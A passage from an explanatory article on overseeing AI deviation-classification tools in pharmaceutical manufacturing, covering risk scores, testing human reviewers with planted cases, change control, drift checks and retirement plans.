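just below the boundary of 10 between moderate and high risk. If assessors decide that classifying the warm tank is safety-critical, the patient factor becomes 3, and the score rises to 23.4, which is very high.

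The base score partly undermines the framework's own principle. A tool that recommends actions scores 5 because a human decides, while a tool that carries out pre-approved actions scores 7. If reviewers accept every suggestion unread, the classifier in effect makes the decisions, and a base score of 7 would raise the result from 9.8 to 13.7, which is high risk. A site should therefore use the lower score only if it has evidence that its reviewers actually decide.

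Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are illustrative. With a narrower set of factors, three of their four example uses dropped by one risk category. They have not yet shown that the framework finds faults better than existing methods, and they plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. The framework's requirement to test the human review is more persuasive than its scores.

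### Acting on a bad result

The right response depends on how many reviewers missed the error. If one reviewer misses planted cases that nearly all the others catch, that person needs retraining and a new test before approving more cases of that type. Posset and colleagues recommend that vial inspectors who fail significantly a second time repeat their eye test, training and qualification. If most reviewers miss the same case, retraining one of them will achieve little. The site should instead change the screen or narrow the tool's use, for instance by no longer letting it propose a class for temperature excursions.

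The site also has to review past decisions, and it should use a different method from the one that failed. Posset and colleagues warn that an automated system that misses certain defects the first time will probably miss them again. The site is likely to miss the same problems if it runs the same model over old deviations or sends them back to the same people with the same screen.

New sites, products and model versions should go through change control, the formal process for assessing and approving a change before it takes effect. Bhandari's client now requires this for new sites. FDA notes that even a vial inspection procedure may not suit a new product or site. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) would require change control for retraining a model, updating its algorithm or using it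 in a new setting. Burugupalli and colleagues add changes to prompts, data sources and access permissions. After such a change, the site needs new planted cases as well as the old ones, because a new model may make different errors, and reviewers who caught the old errors may miss the new ones.

A supplier may also change a hosted model without the site noticing. To detect this, a site could run 50 deviations with known classes through its AI tool every morning, much as manufacturers run a kit of known defects through automated vial inspection machines before and after every batch. This takes little effort because no reviewer is involved. But a fixed set can't show that the plant's work has changed, so Gan and Gan recommend also testing the tool on new cases from current work.

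Sometimes the site should withdraw the tool. Pfizer's Arif Azad told Pharmaceutical Online that routine use should begin only once a company has defined, among other things, its monitoring and a retirement plan. The plan could set conditions for withdrawal, such as a reviewer accepting the tool's classification of a critical deviation as minor, or a catch rate that stays below target after retraining and a new screen. The plan also has to provide people to do the work by hand. If classifying each deviation takes 20 minutes longer without the tool, the illustrative site needs about 670 more hours a year. If it has already cut those hours from the quality unit, it will struggle to switch the tool off.
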